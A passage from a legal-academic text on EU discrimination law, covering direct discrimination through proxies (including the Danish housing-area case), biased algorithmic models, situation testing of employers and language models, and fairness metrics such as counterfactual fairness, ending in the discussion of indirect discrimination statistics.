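Unlike the claimant in *CHEZ*, a claimant does not have to uncover the reason for the treatment if the criterion applied is so closely tied to a protected ground that applying it amounts to applying the ground. Pregnancy is the best-known example. In *Kleist* (2010), an Austrian pension institution dismissed employees once they became entitled to a state pension, which was at 60 for women and 65 for men. The policy did not mention sex, but the Court found direct discrimination because the criterion was inseparable from it. The House of Lords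 reached the same result in *James v Eastleigh* (1990), where a council let people of pensionable age swim free of charge. Mr James, aged 61, had to pay while his wife of the same age did not, and the council's kind motive was irrelevant.

A rule can discriminate directly even if it does not affect every member of the protected group. A rule against pregnant applicants excludes only women, although most women are not pregnant at any given time. In *WABE and Müller* (2021) the Court extended this reasoning to religion. A rule against all visible signs of belief at work is not direct discrimination if the employer applies it generally. A rule against "conspicuous, large-sized" signs can be direct discrimination, because it particularly affects followers of religions that require a head covering.

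The Court has refused to infer ethnic origin from country of birth alone. In *Jyske Finans* (2017), a Danish lender demanded additional proof of identity from borrowers born outside the EU and the European Free Trade Association, among them a Danish citizen born in Bosnia. According to *Discrimination on grounds of racial or ethnic origin* (Math, 2026), the Court reasoned that nobody can presume that each state has only one ethnic group. The indirect discrimination claim also failed, because the claimant had not shown a disadvantage to people of a particular ethnic origin.

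### The Danish housing areas

Denmark relied on *Jyske Finans* in *Slagelse Almennyttige Boligselskab, Afdeling Schackenborgvænge* (2025), which arose from tenants' challenges to its public housing law. Under that law, a housing area becomes a "transformation area" (formerly a "hard ghetto area") if, for five years, it has met at least two of four social criteria, on employment, crime, education and income, and more than half of its residents have been "immigrants and descendants from non-Western countries". Its landlord and municipality must then plan to reduce public family housing to at most 40% of all homes there by 2030, for example by selling or demolishing homes.

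In Ringparken, an estate in Slagelse, 55.6% of residents fell into the category. The landlord decided to sell 136 homes and terminated 17 leases, and five tenants resisted. In Mjølnerparken in Copenhagen, where the figure was about 80%, eleven tenants, all Danish citizens, sued the ministry that had approved the plan.

The Court assessed the role of the disputed criterion by comparing areas above and below its 50% threshold. An area that meets all four social criteria need not adopt a plan if 50% or fewer of its residents are non-Western, while an area above 50% must adopt one even if it meets only two. The difference in treatment therefore appeared to rest mainly on the share of non-Western residents.

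The government denied that this share was based on ethnic origin. It argued that its category combined only birthplace and citizenship and, according to Math, that it covered 88% of the world's population, who have no ethnicity in common. The Court agreed that each element was neutral by itself. But the law combined a person's birthplace with the parents' birthplace and nationality, and sorted the countries into Western and non-Western. Such a combination may be based on ethnic origin even if it covers many origins and includes some people with ties to Western countries. Otherwise, a measure that burdened several ethnic groups at once could fall outside the directive.

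The Court also told the Danish judges to read the preparatory papers. A 2013 paper said that residents should mix across ethnic origins, and the government's 2018 policy paper described a group that did not adopt Danish norms and values. Such passages may show that ethnic origin determined the decision to legislate, and may reveal stereotypes.

The less favourable treatment could be the increased risk of losing one's home, which tenants in comparable areas below the threshold did not face. The Slagelse municipality had chosen who could stay by income and recent criminal record, without reference to origin, but this did not matter because the classification of the area had already exposed all its residents to the risk. If a presumption of discrimination arises, the ministry must prove that the law is in no way based on the ethnic origin of most residents.

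For indirect discrimination, the Court held that the disadvantaged people need not share a single origin, dropping a requirement that had defeated the claim in *Jyske Finans*. It also doubted Denmark's justification, the integration of foreigners from outside the EU, because the law applied to Danish and other EU citizens as well. The Danish judges would have to consider whether the law pursues social cohesion consistently if it tackles the same social problems by other means in areas with fewer non-Western residents.

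Advocate General Ćapeta had found direct discrimination, describing ethnic origin as a division between "us" and "them". The Court left that question to the Danish judges, and Atalay's *When Context Disappears* (2026) criticised the judgment. On 23 November 2026 Denmark's Supreme Court found no direct discrimination in evictions from a third estate, Nøjsomhed in Helsingør, as B.T.'s *Højesteret* (2026) reported. According to MiGAZIN's *Dänemarks „Ghetto-Gesetz“* (2026), seven households had sued, and a conversion had brought the estate below the law's threshold of 1,000 residents, so it avoided a stricter classification. The landlord seems to have acted to avoid that label, which Ringparken already had.

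### The dispute about biased models

A court could look for the Bulgarian company's and the Danish parliament's reasons in statements and documents. A trained model has no reasons, but a court can still examine those of the people who built or bought it. It is controversial whether the model's calculations can also establish direct discrimination when those people meant no harm.

Most legal scholars have treated biased models mainly as a matter of indirect discrimination. Philipp Hacker argued in *Teaching Fairness to Artificial Intelligence* (2018) that direct discrimination would be rare in machine learning. The developer usually leaves out the protected ground, the same formula applies to everybody, and the disadvantage appears only in the results, which closely matches the definition of indirect discrimination. Jeremias Adams-Prassl, Reuben Binns and Aislinn Kelly-Lyth challenged this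 view in *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* (2023). They argued that some common forms of bias fall under the stricter prohibition of direct discrimination, because it requires no intent and covers criteria that are inseparable from a protected ground.

The same three then wrote *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024) with the computer scientist Hilde Weerts. It divides the argument into two tests, both of which must be met. Proxy capacity is whether a variable or combination of variables can stand in for the protected ground. Proxy use is whether the model's output depends on that proxy. How much the tests help a claimant depends on how the protected ground enters the model.

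### The ground as an input

Suppose a bank's credit model contains a column for sex. A woman scores 68, a man with otherwise identical entries scores 71, and the bank lends to applicants who score at least 70. This is the clearest case of direct discrimination, because changing only the entry for sex changes the outcome. The bank cannot defend using the column on the ground that it improved the model's predictions, an argument that failed for insurers in *Test-Achats*.

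The variable plainly determined the outcome for the woman who scored 68, though the bank may reply that one variable among 300 cannot have "determined" anything. A woman who scored 40 and would have scored 43 as a man is in a weaker position, since the bank would have refused her anyway. She can argue that the lower score is itself less favourable treatment, and *CHEZ* gives her some support, because the treatment need not harm a right or legitimate interest. It is uncertain whether a court would accept a claim about a three-point difference that had no consequences. If the variable instead raises women's scores, a man near the threshold has the claim.

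A protected ground can also be an input when the data has no separate column for it. A large language model that ranks CVs receives whatever the applicant wrote, which may include "Mrs", a date of birth or membership of a Catholic youth group.

### An exact proxy

In 2018 Reuters reported that Amazon had abandoned an experimental recruiting tool that marked down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and the graduates of two women's colleges. Adams-Prassl and his co-authors use this as an example of direct discrimination. Almost all graduates of women's colleges are women. The discrimination can be direct even though many women studied elsewhere, just as treating a woman less favourably because she is pregnant is direct sex discrimination even though not all women are pregnant.

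The argument for indirect discrimination is that the law has so far required a very tight link between the criterion and the protected characteristic. In *Jyske Finans*, for example, country of birth was not linked closely enough to ethnic origin. The word "women's" is also a looser proxy for sex than attendance at a women's college, because a man may have coached a women's team. Under *Kleist* and *WABE and Müller*, penalising the college should count as direct discrimination, but penalising the word might not, unless a court looked at the reason for the penalty. The model had learned to penalise the word from ten years of CVs sent to Amazon, mostly by men, so the penalty probably reflected sex rather than the activity listed, such as chess.

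This is the easiest kind of proxy to prove. The claimant needs to know that the variable is in the model and lowers the score, and can use general knowledge or public data to show its link to the protected ground.

### A ground rebuilt from many weak proxies

Suppose a lender records 100 yes-or-no features of loan applicants, each present in 60% of people of one ethnic origin and 40% of everyone else. If the two groups are equally large, guessing a person's origin from one feature is correct 60% of the time. If the features also vary independently within each group, guessing from whether a person has more than 50 of them is correct about 98% of the time. A model that subtracts a fraction of a point for each feature therefore in effect subtracts points for origin, although no single weight looks suspicious.

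*Slagelse* is the best authority for calling this direct discrimination. The Court accepted that individually neutral elements may together be based on ethnic origin, and that the match need not be perfect. *CHEZ* also supports this view. Under that judgment, a criterion is not apparently neutral if it is "equivalent to" the protected characteristic, and a count that identifies origin 98% of the time is close to equivalent.

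However, the Court defines ethnic origin partly by birthplace and nationality, but not by phone models or shopping hours. The Danish parliament also chose its combination of criteria and left papers that discussed ethnicity, whereas nobody chose the combination in the bank's model. Almost any detailed dataset allows someone to reconstruct a person's origin, so that possibility alone does not show what the model does with the data.

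*Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* answers that last point by requiring proxy use. One way to test for use is to look only at applicants of the same origin. If the 100 features still predict who repays, there is a reason to rely on them that is independent of origin. If they predict nothing within either group, they only tell the groups apart. Real models will mostly fall between these extremes, and no court has said how much reliance is enough. A claimant who can show that the features reconstruct origin almost perfectly and have little other use has a serious argument for direct discrimination. With weaker evidence, indirect discrimination is the safer claim.

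The bank's own conduct may matter more than the model's mathematics. The ruling in *CHEZ* covers measures "introduced and/or maintained" for reasons relating to ethnic origin. A bank maintains its model for such a reason if it learns from an audit that the model marks down Roma applicants and keeps it because managers believe that Roma are bad payers. The argument for direct discrimination is much weaker if the bank keeps the model only because replacing it is expensive.

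### Lower accuracy for one group

A delivery company checks its couriers' identity by comparing a selfie with a stored photograph. The software wrongly rejects one white courier in 1,000 and one Black courier in 100, and the company suspends every courier the software rejects. The software applies the same threshold to every face and has no variable for origin.

The suspended Black courier's case fits indirect discrimination better than direct discrimination, because the check is a practice that puts Black couriers at a particular disadvantage. He can say that his skin colour caused the error, since a lighter-skinned man would have passed. But the same reasoning would turn most indirect discrimination into direct discrimination. A woman excluded by a minimum height would probably have been tall enough as a man, yet the law treats height requirements as indirectly discriminatory. Under *CHEZ*,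 the protected ground must determine the decision to impose the treatment, and the company decided to suspend everyone who fails the check. The case would change if the company had seen the error rates and accepted them because it cared less about losing Black couriers.

A credit model can be less accurate for one group and still reject both groups at the same rate. Suppose it approves 50 of every 100 applicants in each of two groups, and 50 in each group are creditworthy. It makes 10 errors in the majority group and 30 in the minority, split evenly between wrongful refusals and wrongful approvals. It therefore refuses 10% of creditworthy majority applicants and 30% of creditworthy minority applicants. A claimant must persuade the court to compare only creditworthy applicants, because a comparison of all applicants shows no disadvantage.

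### What the label changes

A model operator's evidence that a score predicts defaults well can begin to justify indirect discrimination. It is irrelevant to a claim of direct discrimination, unless the claim concerns age or the evidence helps to prove that the protected ground played no part.

To prove direct discrimination in an automated decision, a claimant needs evidence of why a criterion was used, or evidence that it is inseparably linked to a protected ground. This usually means information about the model's variables or about what its operator knew. To prove indirect discrimination, she can compare outcomes between groups without examining the model, but she needs data on many people.

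Critics of a wide definition of direct discrimination object that if a model discriminated directly whenever someone could infer ethnic origin from its inputs, a lender could not justify even a tiny effect, whatever the benefits. A narrow definition would let an operator justify a penalty by the model's accuracy, even if no manager could lawfully have written that penalty into a policy. Requiring proof that the model uses the proxy avoids the first result, but claimants would then need technical evidence that perhaps only the operator has. The tenants in Slagelse and Copenhagen pleaded direct discrimination first and indirect discrimination in the alternative, and a claimant facing a model has good reason to do the same.

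## Testing the treatment of one person against similar persons

A claimant who cannot learn a respondent's reasons can sometimes test for discrimination by sending two applications that match in every relevant respect except a protected ground and comparing the answers. Lawyers call this situation testing. Economists use the same design to measure discrimination across a labour market, and computer scientists have turned it into calculations that search records of past decisions for individual discrimination, meaning worse treatment of one person than of similar persons. In law, the closest concept is direct discrimination.

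### Matched applications

Some testers go in person, as when a Black couple and a white couple ask to view the same flat. Others send documents, such as CVs with equivalent qualifications and experience. They assign the names at random, send the CVs to real vacancies and count the invitations. Two CVs are never equally attractive in every detail, and random assignment prevents the better one from always carrying the same kind of name.

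The economist Doris Weichselbaumer sent 1,474 applications for office jobs in Germany, all with a photograph of the same woman. As she reported in 2016, 18.8% of employers responded positively when the applicant's name was Sandra Bauer and 13.5% when it was Meryem Öztürk. When Meryem Öztürk wore a headscarf in the photograph, 4.2% did. In 2021 the research department of the French labour ministry published the results of a test with about 9,600 fictitious applications for 2,400 vacancies. Applicants with North African names were 31.5% less likely to hear from the recruiter than applicants with French names.

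These averages cover many employers, so they cannot show that a particular employer discriminated against a particular applicant. A claimant has to test the respondent itself, and a single pair of applications is weak evidence. Suppose an unbiased recruiter has time to invite only 30% of equally good applicants and picks them by chance. In 21% of pairs (0.3 × 0.7), the recruiter will invite the first applicant and not the second. The same result in all five of five separate pairs would happen by chance about four times in 10,000.

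Testers can easily repeat a test when software makes the selection, because a tester with access can submit a thousand CVs in an afternoon. In 2024 Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan ran such tests on language models that match CVs to job descriptions, and the models favoured CVs with names common among white Americans in 85% of the tests. In 2025 Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks gave chat models more realistic instructions, including details of the company, and found differences of up to 12% in interview rates in favour of Black and female applicants. The direction of the bias therefore depends on the model and its instructions, so a claimant needs results from the respondent's own system, run with the respondent's settings.

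A well-run test comes closer to the directives' hypothetical comparator than any of the calculations described below, because the respondent shows how it would have treated such a person. But changing the name doesn't change proxies such as the postcode, so a model that relies on them may pass the test. José Fernando Lousada Arochena, a judge at the High Court of Justice of Galicia, concludes in *Proving Discrimination* that situation tests are suitable for proving direct but not indirect discrimination.

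### Courts and staged applications

The Brussels Times' *Rejected for being 'too old' or wearing a headscarf* (2026) describes an accountant who won her case in May 2025 because an internal email called her "not too bad, but Black and/or old". Most rejected applicants receive no such email, so it matters whether courts accept staged applications as evidence. The directives do not mention staged applications, and the *Handbook on European non-discrimination law*, as reproduced in LawEuro's *Procedural issues in non-discrimination law*, notes only that some national jurisdictions accept them.

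Germany's highest civil court ruled on such a test on 29 January 2026. A woman looking for a flat had sent an estate agent identical enquiries under different names. The agent rejected those with foreign-sounding names and accepted those with German ones. According to *ethnic discrimination*, a page by the German anti-discrimination organisation BUG, the court held that such tests can plausibly establish ethnic discrimination and that agents are liable independently of the landlord. Kirschner (2026) reports that using a false name was lawful because the woman really wanted a flat. The agent had to pay her €3,000. A local court in Hamburg had already dealt with a similar test in 2017.

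Her sincere interest in the flat mattered for another reason too. In *Kratzer* (2016) the Court of Justice held that somebody who applies for a job only to claim compensation is not seeking employment and cannot rely on the directives on equal treatment at work. A volunteer who does not want the job may therefore provide evidence for another person's claim but have no claim of her own. National law can give testers more protection. France's criminal code expressly covers discrimination against people who asked for a service only to expose the practice, and in 2008 Sweden's Supreme Court awarded damages to law students who had tested whether nightclubs would admit them.

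In Belgium, labour inspectors in Brussels may test for discrimination by sending anonymous applications under rules introduced in 2017 and 2018. Patrick Charlier, director of the Belgian equality body Unia, told The Brussels Times that the inspectors had too few resources to do so systematically and called the results "relatively disappointing". Unia runs its own tests and advises private testers to use genuine profiles. Ringelheim (2019) discusses situation testing alongside statistics as a means of proof in Belgium, France and Ireland.

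Lousada Arochena knew of no relevant Spanish judgments, so he proposed three conditions for such tests. The tester must already suspect discrimination, because a test limits the respondent's rights of defence. The testers must not provoke the refusal, and they must match in every characteristic relevant to the job or service. The first condition would exclude random checks of employers whom nobody has accused. The German claimant would probably have met it, because refusals under a name like her own had given her reason to suspect discrimination.

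### Nearest neighbours in a bank's records

A claimant who cannot stage applications may still have records of how the respondent treated others. In 2011 the computer scientists Binh Luong Thanh, Salvatore Ruggieri and Franco Turini developed a way to run a situation test on such records. Their method searches past applicants for the people most similar to the claimant, first in her own group and then in the other.

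The search needs a measure of distance between two applicants, x and z, each described by m entries such as income and job title:

d(x, z) = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₘ) ÷ m

Each dᵢ is the distance between the two applicants on the i-th entry. For a number, it is the difference between their values divided by the difference between the highest and lowest values in the records. For a category, it is 0 if the entries match and 1 if they do not. The protected ground itself is left out. The method then finds the k nearest women and the k nearest men and compares how often the bank refused them:

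Δp = p₁ − p₀

Here p₁ is the share of refusals among the k nearest women and p₀ is the share among the k nearest men. A Δp above a tolerated difference, usually zero, counts as potential discrimination.

Suppose a bank refuses credit to a woman who earns €2,600 a month and has been in her job for three years. With k = 10, the records show that the bank accepted 8 of the 10 nearest men and 3 of the 10 nearest women. So p₁ is 0.7, p₀ is 0.2 and Δp is 0.5. To allow for chance, one subtracts a margin:

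Δp − 1.645 × √((p₁(1 − p₁) + p₀(1 − p₀)) ÷ k)

The value 1.645 corresponds to a 5% risk of error in one direction. The margin is 0.32 and the lower limit is 0.18, which is above zero. The formula is only approximate for such small groups. An exact calculation shows that if the 11 approvals were handed out at random among the 20 people, the men would receive at least eight about 3.5% of the time. The figure is 7% if equally large differences in favour of women also count.

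The strength of this evidence depends on the distance measure. Suppose the measure uses only income and years in the job, years range from 0 to 40, and one applicant in the records earns €41,000 a month, so incomes span €40,000. A man who earns €3,600 and has also been in his job for three years is then at a distance of 0.0125 from the claimant. A man who earns the same as she does but has been in his job for seven years is at 0.05. Under this measure, the man who earns €1,000 more than she does is therefore the closer match.

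If the bank's expert removes the one very rich applicant, incomes span only €8,000. The first man's distance rises to 0.0625, and the second man is now nearer. The ten nearest men now mostly earn about €2,600. Suppose the bank accepted 4 of them and, as before, 3 of the 10 nearest women. Δp falls to 0.1, well within the margin of 0.35. Both results are compatible with a bank that lends to everyone who earns more than €2,800. The first result was large because men in the records earn more on average, so a loose measure of income brought in more men than women above that limit.

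Categories can also distort the comparison, because a different job title adds as much distance as the whole gap between the poorest and the richest applicant. *From Laws to Algorithms Detecting Unfairness in Machine Learning Models* (2024) describes a method by Lenders and Calders that learns from data how much weight each variable should have. The paper still lists the need for a distance function as a drawback of such methods. Weights learned from biased decisions may also carry the bias into the test. *Situation Testing-Based Discrimination Discovery* uses a causal network, a diagram of which variables influence which, to choose the variables on which people should be similar.

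Variables shaped by sex cause a different problem. Suppose the claimant took two years off after a birth, and the bank's expert adds the length of career breaks to the similarity measure. The nearest men are then the few who also stopped working for two years, often because of illness or unemployment. If the bank accepted 3 of those 10 men, Δp is zero. Whether to include the break is a legal question, not a statistical one. It depends on the test of comparability, and so on whether a past break matters for repaying a loan.

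The neighbours are real people whom the respondent has treated, so they resemble the directives' present and past comparators. Together they give an estimate of how the bank would have treated a man like her. The estimate is less reliable the more the men differ from her, and the tenth nearest may be quite unlike her, so a careful expert sets a maximum distance and reports when too few men fall within it.

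### Similar people, similar outcomes

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, turned the idea of similarity into a condition that a decision system must meet for every pair of people. Researchers call it individual fairness:

D(Mx, My) ≤ d(x, y)

Here x and y are any two people, and M is the decision system, which may involve chance. Mx is the set of probabilities that M gives to each outcome for x, for example a 30% chance of a loan and a 70% chance of refusal. D is the distance between two such sets of probabilities, and d(x, y) is the distance between the two people for the task, from 0 to 1. With only two outcomes, the simplest version of D is the difference between the two chances of approval. If the refused woman had a 30% chance of approval and a man had an 80% chance, D is 0.5, and the system breaks the condition unless d(x, y) is at least 0.5.

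The condition does not specify d, the measure of how similar two people are. Dwork and colleagues wanted it to be public and open to revision, and expected a regulator or a civil rights organisation to propose it. They admitted that justifying the assumption that such a measure would be available was among the most challenging parts of their framework. In EU law, judges decide after the event whether people are similar with respect to the benefit at issue, so nobody has published a measure that a bank could apply in advance.

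Even with an agreed measure of similarity, the condition differs from the legal definition of discrimination in two ways. First, an ordinary cut-off violates the condition. A bank that lends only to people who earn more than €2,800 treats applicants earning €2,799 and €2,801 as differently as possible although they are almost identical, and to comply it would have to decide by lottery near the limit. The bank has not discriminated in the legal sense, because the difference in treatment has nothing to do with a protected ground. Second, a bank can satisfy the condition while treating women worse than men if the measure places the two groups far apart, for instance because it gives great weight to career breaks.

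A related score, called consistency, measures how often people receive the same decision as their nearest neighbours from any group. *A survey on measuring indirect discrimination in machine learning* (2015) points out that in a segregated town, a system that rejects all Black residents and accepts all white ones can score perfectly, because everyone's nearest neighbours belong to their own group. In a discrimination claim, the neighbours must therefore include people without the protected characteristic.

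### Changing sex and its consequences

The methods so far keep the claimant's income fixed. But if women earn less partly because they are women, a man in her place might have earned more. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, built this into a definition. A decision is counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to another group, with all the consequences of that change:

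P(Ŷₐ(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷₐ′(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

A is the protected ground, a is its actual value (woman) and a′ is another value (man). X is the person's other recorded features, with values x. Ŷ is the decision and y is a possible result, such as refusal. U is everything unrecorded that influences the features but does not depend on sex, such as talent or luck. Ŷₐ′(U) is the decision that the same U would have led to if A had been a′. The equation requires each result to have the same probability in the actual and the imagined world, given this person's recorded data.

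Calculating the imagined world requires a causal model, meaning equations for how the ground affects each feature. In this example, monthly income is 3,000 − 500A + U, where A is 1 for a woman and 0 for a man. The calculation has three steps.

1. Work out U from the facts. The claimant earns €2,600, so U is 100.
2. Change A from 1 to 0.
3. Recalculate the income with the same U. It is now €3,100.

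The bank with the €2,800 limit refuses her but would have lent to her male counterpart, so its decision is not counterfactually fair. If experts put the effect of sex at €150 rather than €500, U would become −250 and the counterpart would earn €2,750. The bank would then refuse him too, so the same decision would be counterfactually fair.

The term also has a looser meaning. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025), a survey, describes a test that changes the protected ground while all other attributes stay constant, and reports a score for the share of people whose result would flip. Kusner and colleagues instead hold constant only what the ground does not influence. A company that reports a low flip rate under the looser version has shown that its model hardly uses the ground as an input, but it has not tested whether the model uses proxies for the ground. The survey adds that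 neither group measures nor these scores can be applied directly when data on the protected ground are incomplete.

The paper's own example shows how its definition can conflict with EU law. Suppose aggressive drivers prefer red cars, and so do members of one ethnic group, who are no more likely than others to have accidents. An insurer that charges more for red cars overcharges that group. In a simple linear model, the insurer can cancel this effect by including ethnic origin in the formula. It would then be using a protected ground as an input, and a customer whose premium rose as a result could claim direct discrimination.

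Researchers also dispute whether the definition concerns individuals. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that any system that satisfies it accepts each group at the same rate, and that any system with equal rates can be made to satisfy it with a trivial change. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) rejects this equivalence. If Rosenblatt and Witter are right, a claimant could get much of the same evidence from acceptance rates without defending a causal model.

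### Counterfactual situation testing

*Counterfactual Situation Testing* (Alvarez and Ruggieri, 2023) combines the imagined counterpart with the search for neighbours. It compares the women nearest to the claimant with the men nearest to her male counterpart, and calculates Δp as before. In the credit example, the search for men would start from an income of €3,100. If the bank accepted all 10 men nearest to that income and 3 of the 10 women nearest to the claimant, Δp would be 0.7.

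In the extended version, Alvarez and Ruggieri (2025) tested this on 5,000 invented loan applicants, 1,712 of them women, and deliberately lowered the women's salaries and account balances. With k = 15, ordinary situation testing flagged 55 women and the new method flagged 288. For the women whom only the new method flagged, the bank had refused 99% of the nearest men, because those men were as poor as the women, but only 5% of the men near the women's imagined counterparts.

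In one of their examples, a woman earns $35,000, and her male counterpart would earn $50,796 and have about twice her savings. The bank would still refuse him, because its rule requires salary plus five times savings to exceed $225,000. The adjustment does not change the decision in her case, which shows that bias in society does not make every refusal discriminatory.

Comparing the claimant with similar people also avoids relying on a single imagined person. A claimant and her imagined male counterpart may both get a loan, which makes the decision counterfactually fair, while the bank refuses half the women similar to her and none of the men similar to him. Under this method, that counts as potential discrimination. A court might disagree, because she would not have been treated less favourably herself.

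A second experiment used records of 21,790 American law school applicants and an admissions rule devised for the study. For race, the new method flagged 256 people and ordinary testing flagged 33. For sex, the new method flagged 78 and ordinary testing 77, so the new method makes much difference only where the causal model gives the ground a strong influence. Testing non-white women as one combined group flagged 130 people, but only 8 met both the race test and the sex test when these were run separately. Tests that consider one ground at a time would miss claimants like Dr Parris.

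### Can only the ground change?

The American legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann objected in 2018 to the idea behind all these tests. She argued that one cannot change a person's race and keep the rest of their life the same, because race has shaped where people live, which schools they attended and what they earn. A white person with an identical record is therefore not the same person with a different skin colour, and an all-else-equal comparison treats the results of past discrimination as neutral facts. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) adds the difficulty that, before asking what would have happened to somebody of another race, one must choose which imagined worlds to consider and what makes one of them close to ours.

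Field testers only need to change what the recruiter believes about an applicant's race, not the race itself, and a name on a CV does that. D. James Greiner and Donald Rubin defended this approach in 2011. A name may also suggest social class or poor language skills, so the test does not isolate ethnic origin perfectly. But a recruiter who assumes that Ms Öztürk speaks bad German is acting on an ethnic stereotype, which under *CHEZ* can itself point to discrimination.

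For tests on records, Alvarez and Ruggieri accept much of the objection and let the other features change along with the protected ground. The dispute then becomes which causal model to use. Alvarez and Ruggieri concede that no model is the one true description and propose that the people concerned agree on one. Opponents in a lawsuit will rarely agree, since the choice between €500 and €150 can decide the case. A claimant could instead run the test under several plausible models and rely on the result only if it holds under all of them. The two researchers expect all-else-equal comparisons to remain the usual choice because they are easier to explain.

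Under *Römer* and *Hay*, two people need to be alike only in what matters for the benefit, so a claimant need not work out how their whole life would have differed had they belonged to another group. This favours all-else-equal tests for direct discrimination over counterfactual ones. Income matters for repaying a loan, and a bank will object that a man who earns €3,100 is not in a comparable situation to a woman who earns €2,600. The man imagined in a counterfactual test is therefore a poor hypothetical comparator in a credit case, however carefully an expert has calculated his income. Alvarez and Ruggieri accordingly present their method as a test for indirect discrimination, in which the bank may still justify its use of income.

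An imagined male comparator might fit better in a dispute about pay. Suppose a firm bases starting salaries on applicants' previous pay, and a woman there has no male colleague doing equal work. Her previous pay does not affect the value of her work, so the firm cannot easily use it to argue that she and the imagined man are not comparable. Where Article 19 of the Pay Transparency Directive applies, she could use the comparison with him as evidence.

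## Proving indirect discrimination

A claim of indirect discrimination starts from a rule that the respondent applies to everybody, whereas matched applications and nearest neighbours show how a respondent treats similar people. The claimant must show that the rule puts her group at a "particular disadvantage". She doesn't need to identify a colleague who was treated better, and the respondent's reasons for adopting the rule do not matter at this stage. Disputes are mostly about which people to count, how to compare the groups, and how large the gap between them must be.

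### From required figures to likely effects

The Court of Justice developed the concept of indirect discrimination in cases about part-time workers, most of whom were women. In *Bilka* (1986), on a department store's pension scheme, it asked whether excluding part-timers affected far more women than men, so a claimant needed figures. Later judgments worded this test differently, and Advocate General Léger listed the variants in *Nolte* (1995). The *Handbook on European non-discrimination law* reproduces his list in its chapter *Role of statistics and other data*. Léger noted that the Court had inferred discrimination in an earlier case where 89% of the people affected were women, and thought that 60% would probably be far too little. A 1997 directive on the burden of proof in sex discrimination cases put the numerical approach into legislation. Under it, a neutral rule was indirectly discriminatory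 only if it disadvantaged "a substantially higher proportion of the members of one sex".

The Court was already using a looser test for workers who move between member states. In *O'Flynn* (1996), the United Kingdom paid for funerals only if the burial took place in the country. The Court held that a migrant worker had to show only that the rule was liable to affect a much higher proportion of migrants, not that it did so in practice. The two directives of 2000 followed this model with the words "would put", and a directive of 2002 extended the wording to sex equality at work.

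Under this wording, a court can reason from a rule's likely effects. *HK Danmark* (2013) concerned a Danish law that let employers dismiss staff at one month's notice after 120 days of paid sick leave within a year. Without comparing sickness statistics, the Court reasoned that disabled workers are more likely to reach 120 days because they risk illnesses connected with their disability as well as the illnesses anyone can catch. *Kalliri* (2017) concerned a minimum height of 1.70 metres for Greek police cadets. The Court relied on the Greek court's statement that far more women than men are shorter than that.

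Statistics are still the usual evidence in sex discrimination cases, but their legal status has changed. In *KfH Kuratorium für Dialyse und Nierentransplantation* (2024), a German dispute about overtime pay, the Court stated that the definition of indirect discrimination contains no quantitative element. National courts must examine all relevant qualitative evidence, and statistics are only one kind of evidence they can use.

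Reasoning about a rule's likely effects works best when the link between the rule and the group is well known, as with height and sex. It helps much less against a trained model. Nobody can tell from reading a list of 300 weights whether the model will reject more women than men, so a claimant will normally have to count how many of each it rejects.

### The comparison in *Seymour-Smith*

The Court set out the method of counting in *Regina v Secretary of State for Employment, ex parte Nicole Seymour-Smith* (1999). In 1985 the British government had extended to all employers a rule that employees could claim compensation for unfair dismissal only after two years in the job. Ms Seymour-Smith and Ms Perez, who lost their jobs after about fifteen months, argued that fewer women than men could meet the condition.

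The parties proposed three tests. The two women argued that the difference only had to be more than minimal if the statistics covered the whole workforce and showed a long-term pattern. The government argued that the impact had to be markedly different. The Commission suggested asking whether the difference was statistically significant, meaning too large to be plausibly due to chance.

The Court adopted none of these tests as such. It told the national court to work out the proportions of men who could and could not meet the condition, do the same for women, and compare the results. Counting the people affected is not enough, because the count depends on how many men and women have jobs. In a firm with 900 men and 100 women, for example, a rule that excludes 10% of the men and 50% of the women affects 90 men but only 50 women.

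In 1985, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met the two-year condition. The test was whether a "considerably smaller percentage" of women than men could meet it, and the Court thought that, on the face of it, these figures did not show this. It gave no calculation and looked only at the people who met the condition. By that measure the gap seems modest, since the women's rate was 89% of the men's. The gap looks larger among the people who did not meet the condition. The rule left 31.1% of women and 22.6% of men without protection, so women were 1.4 times as likely to be excluded.

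The national court must also decide the date at which to assess whether a rule is lawful. A rule that was lawful when a government adopted it may be unlawful when applied later, so statistics compiled after its adoption can count. It must check whether the figures cover enough people and reflect more than chance or a short-term phenomenon, a requirement the Court took from *Enderby* (1993).

### Smaller gaps that last

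The Court added that a smaller gap can also point to discrimination if it is "persistent and relatively constant" over many years. It left the national court to decide what to conclude from such figures, and British judges disagreed.

In *Secretary of State For Employment, Ex Parte Seymour Smith and Another* (2000), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, considered nine years of figures that both sides accepted. The gap between the percentages of men and women who met the condition stayed between 7.8 and 8.8 points from 1985 to 1990. It fell to 7.1 points in 1991, the year of the dismissals, and to 4.3 by 1993. The first court had found that the gap was not considerable. The Court of Appeal disagreed, partly because the gap was consistent and partly because 370,000 fewer women than expected had protection in 1985.

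Lord Nicholls called the figures "borderline country". In his view the law always requires a considerable disparity, but a smaller difference can count as considerable if it lasts. He considered a ratio of ten men to nine women across a whole country's workforce for about seven years to be enough. Lord Slynn replied that a gap too small to matter in 1985 could hardly become discriminatory by 1991, when it had slightly narrowed. Three of the five judges accepted that the rule had a disparate impact, but the two women lost because those three considered the rule justified.

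Lord Nicholls's reading seems better. If persistence could never turn an insufficient gap into a sufficient one, the Court's additional sentence would have no purpose. Duration also helps to exclude chance. Suppose a screening tool invites 40% of men and 37% of women, and women do worse in each of twelve consecutive months. If the tool favoured neither sex, women would do worse in all twelve months about once in 4,000 times. This doesn't settle whether a three-point gap is large enough to matter legally. An employer who replaces the model every few months will probably argue that each version starts a new series, but a claimant can answer that she is challenging the practice of screening with such tools.

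### Choosing the pool

The pool is the group of people included in the percentage calculations. The Court includes everyone subject to the rule that creates the difference in treatment, then asks what share of the men and what share of the women in the pool the rule harms. Each of these steps has been decisive in some cases.

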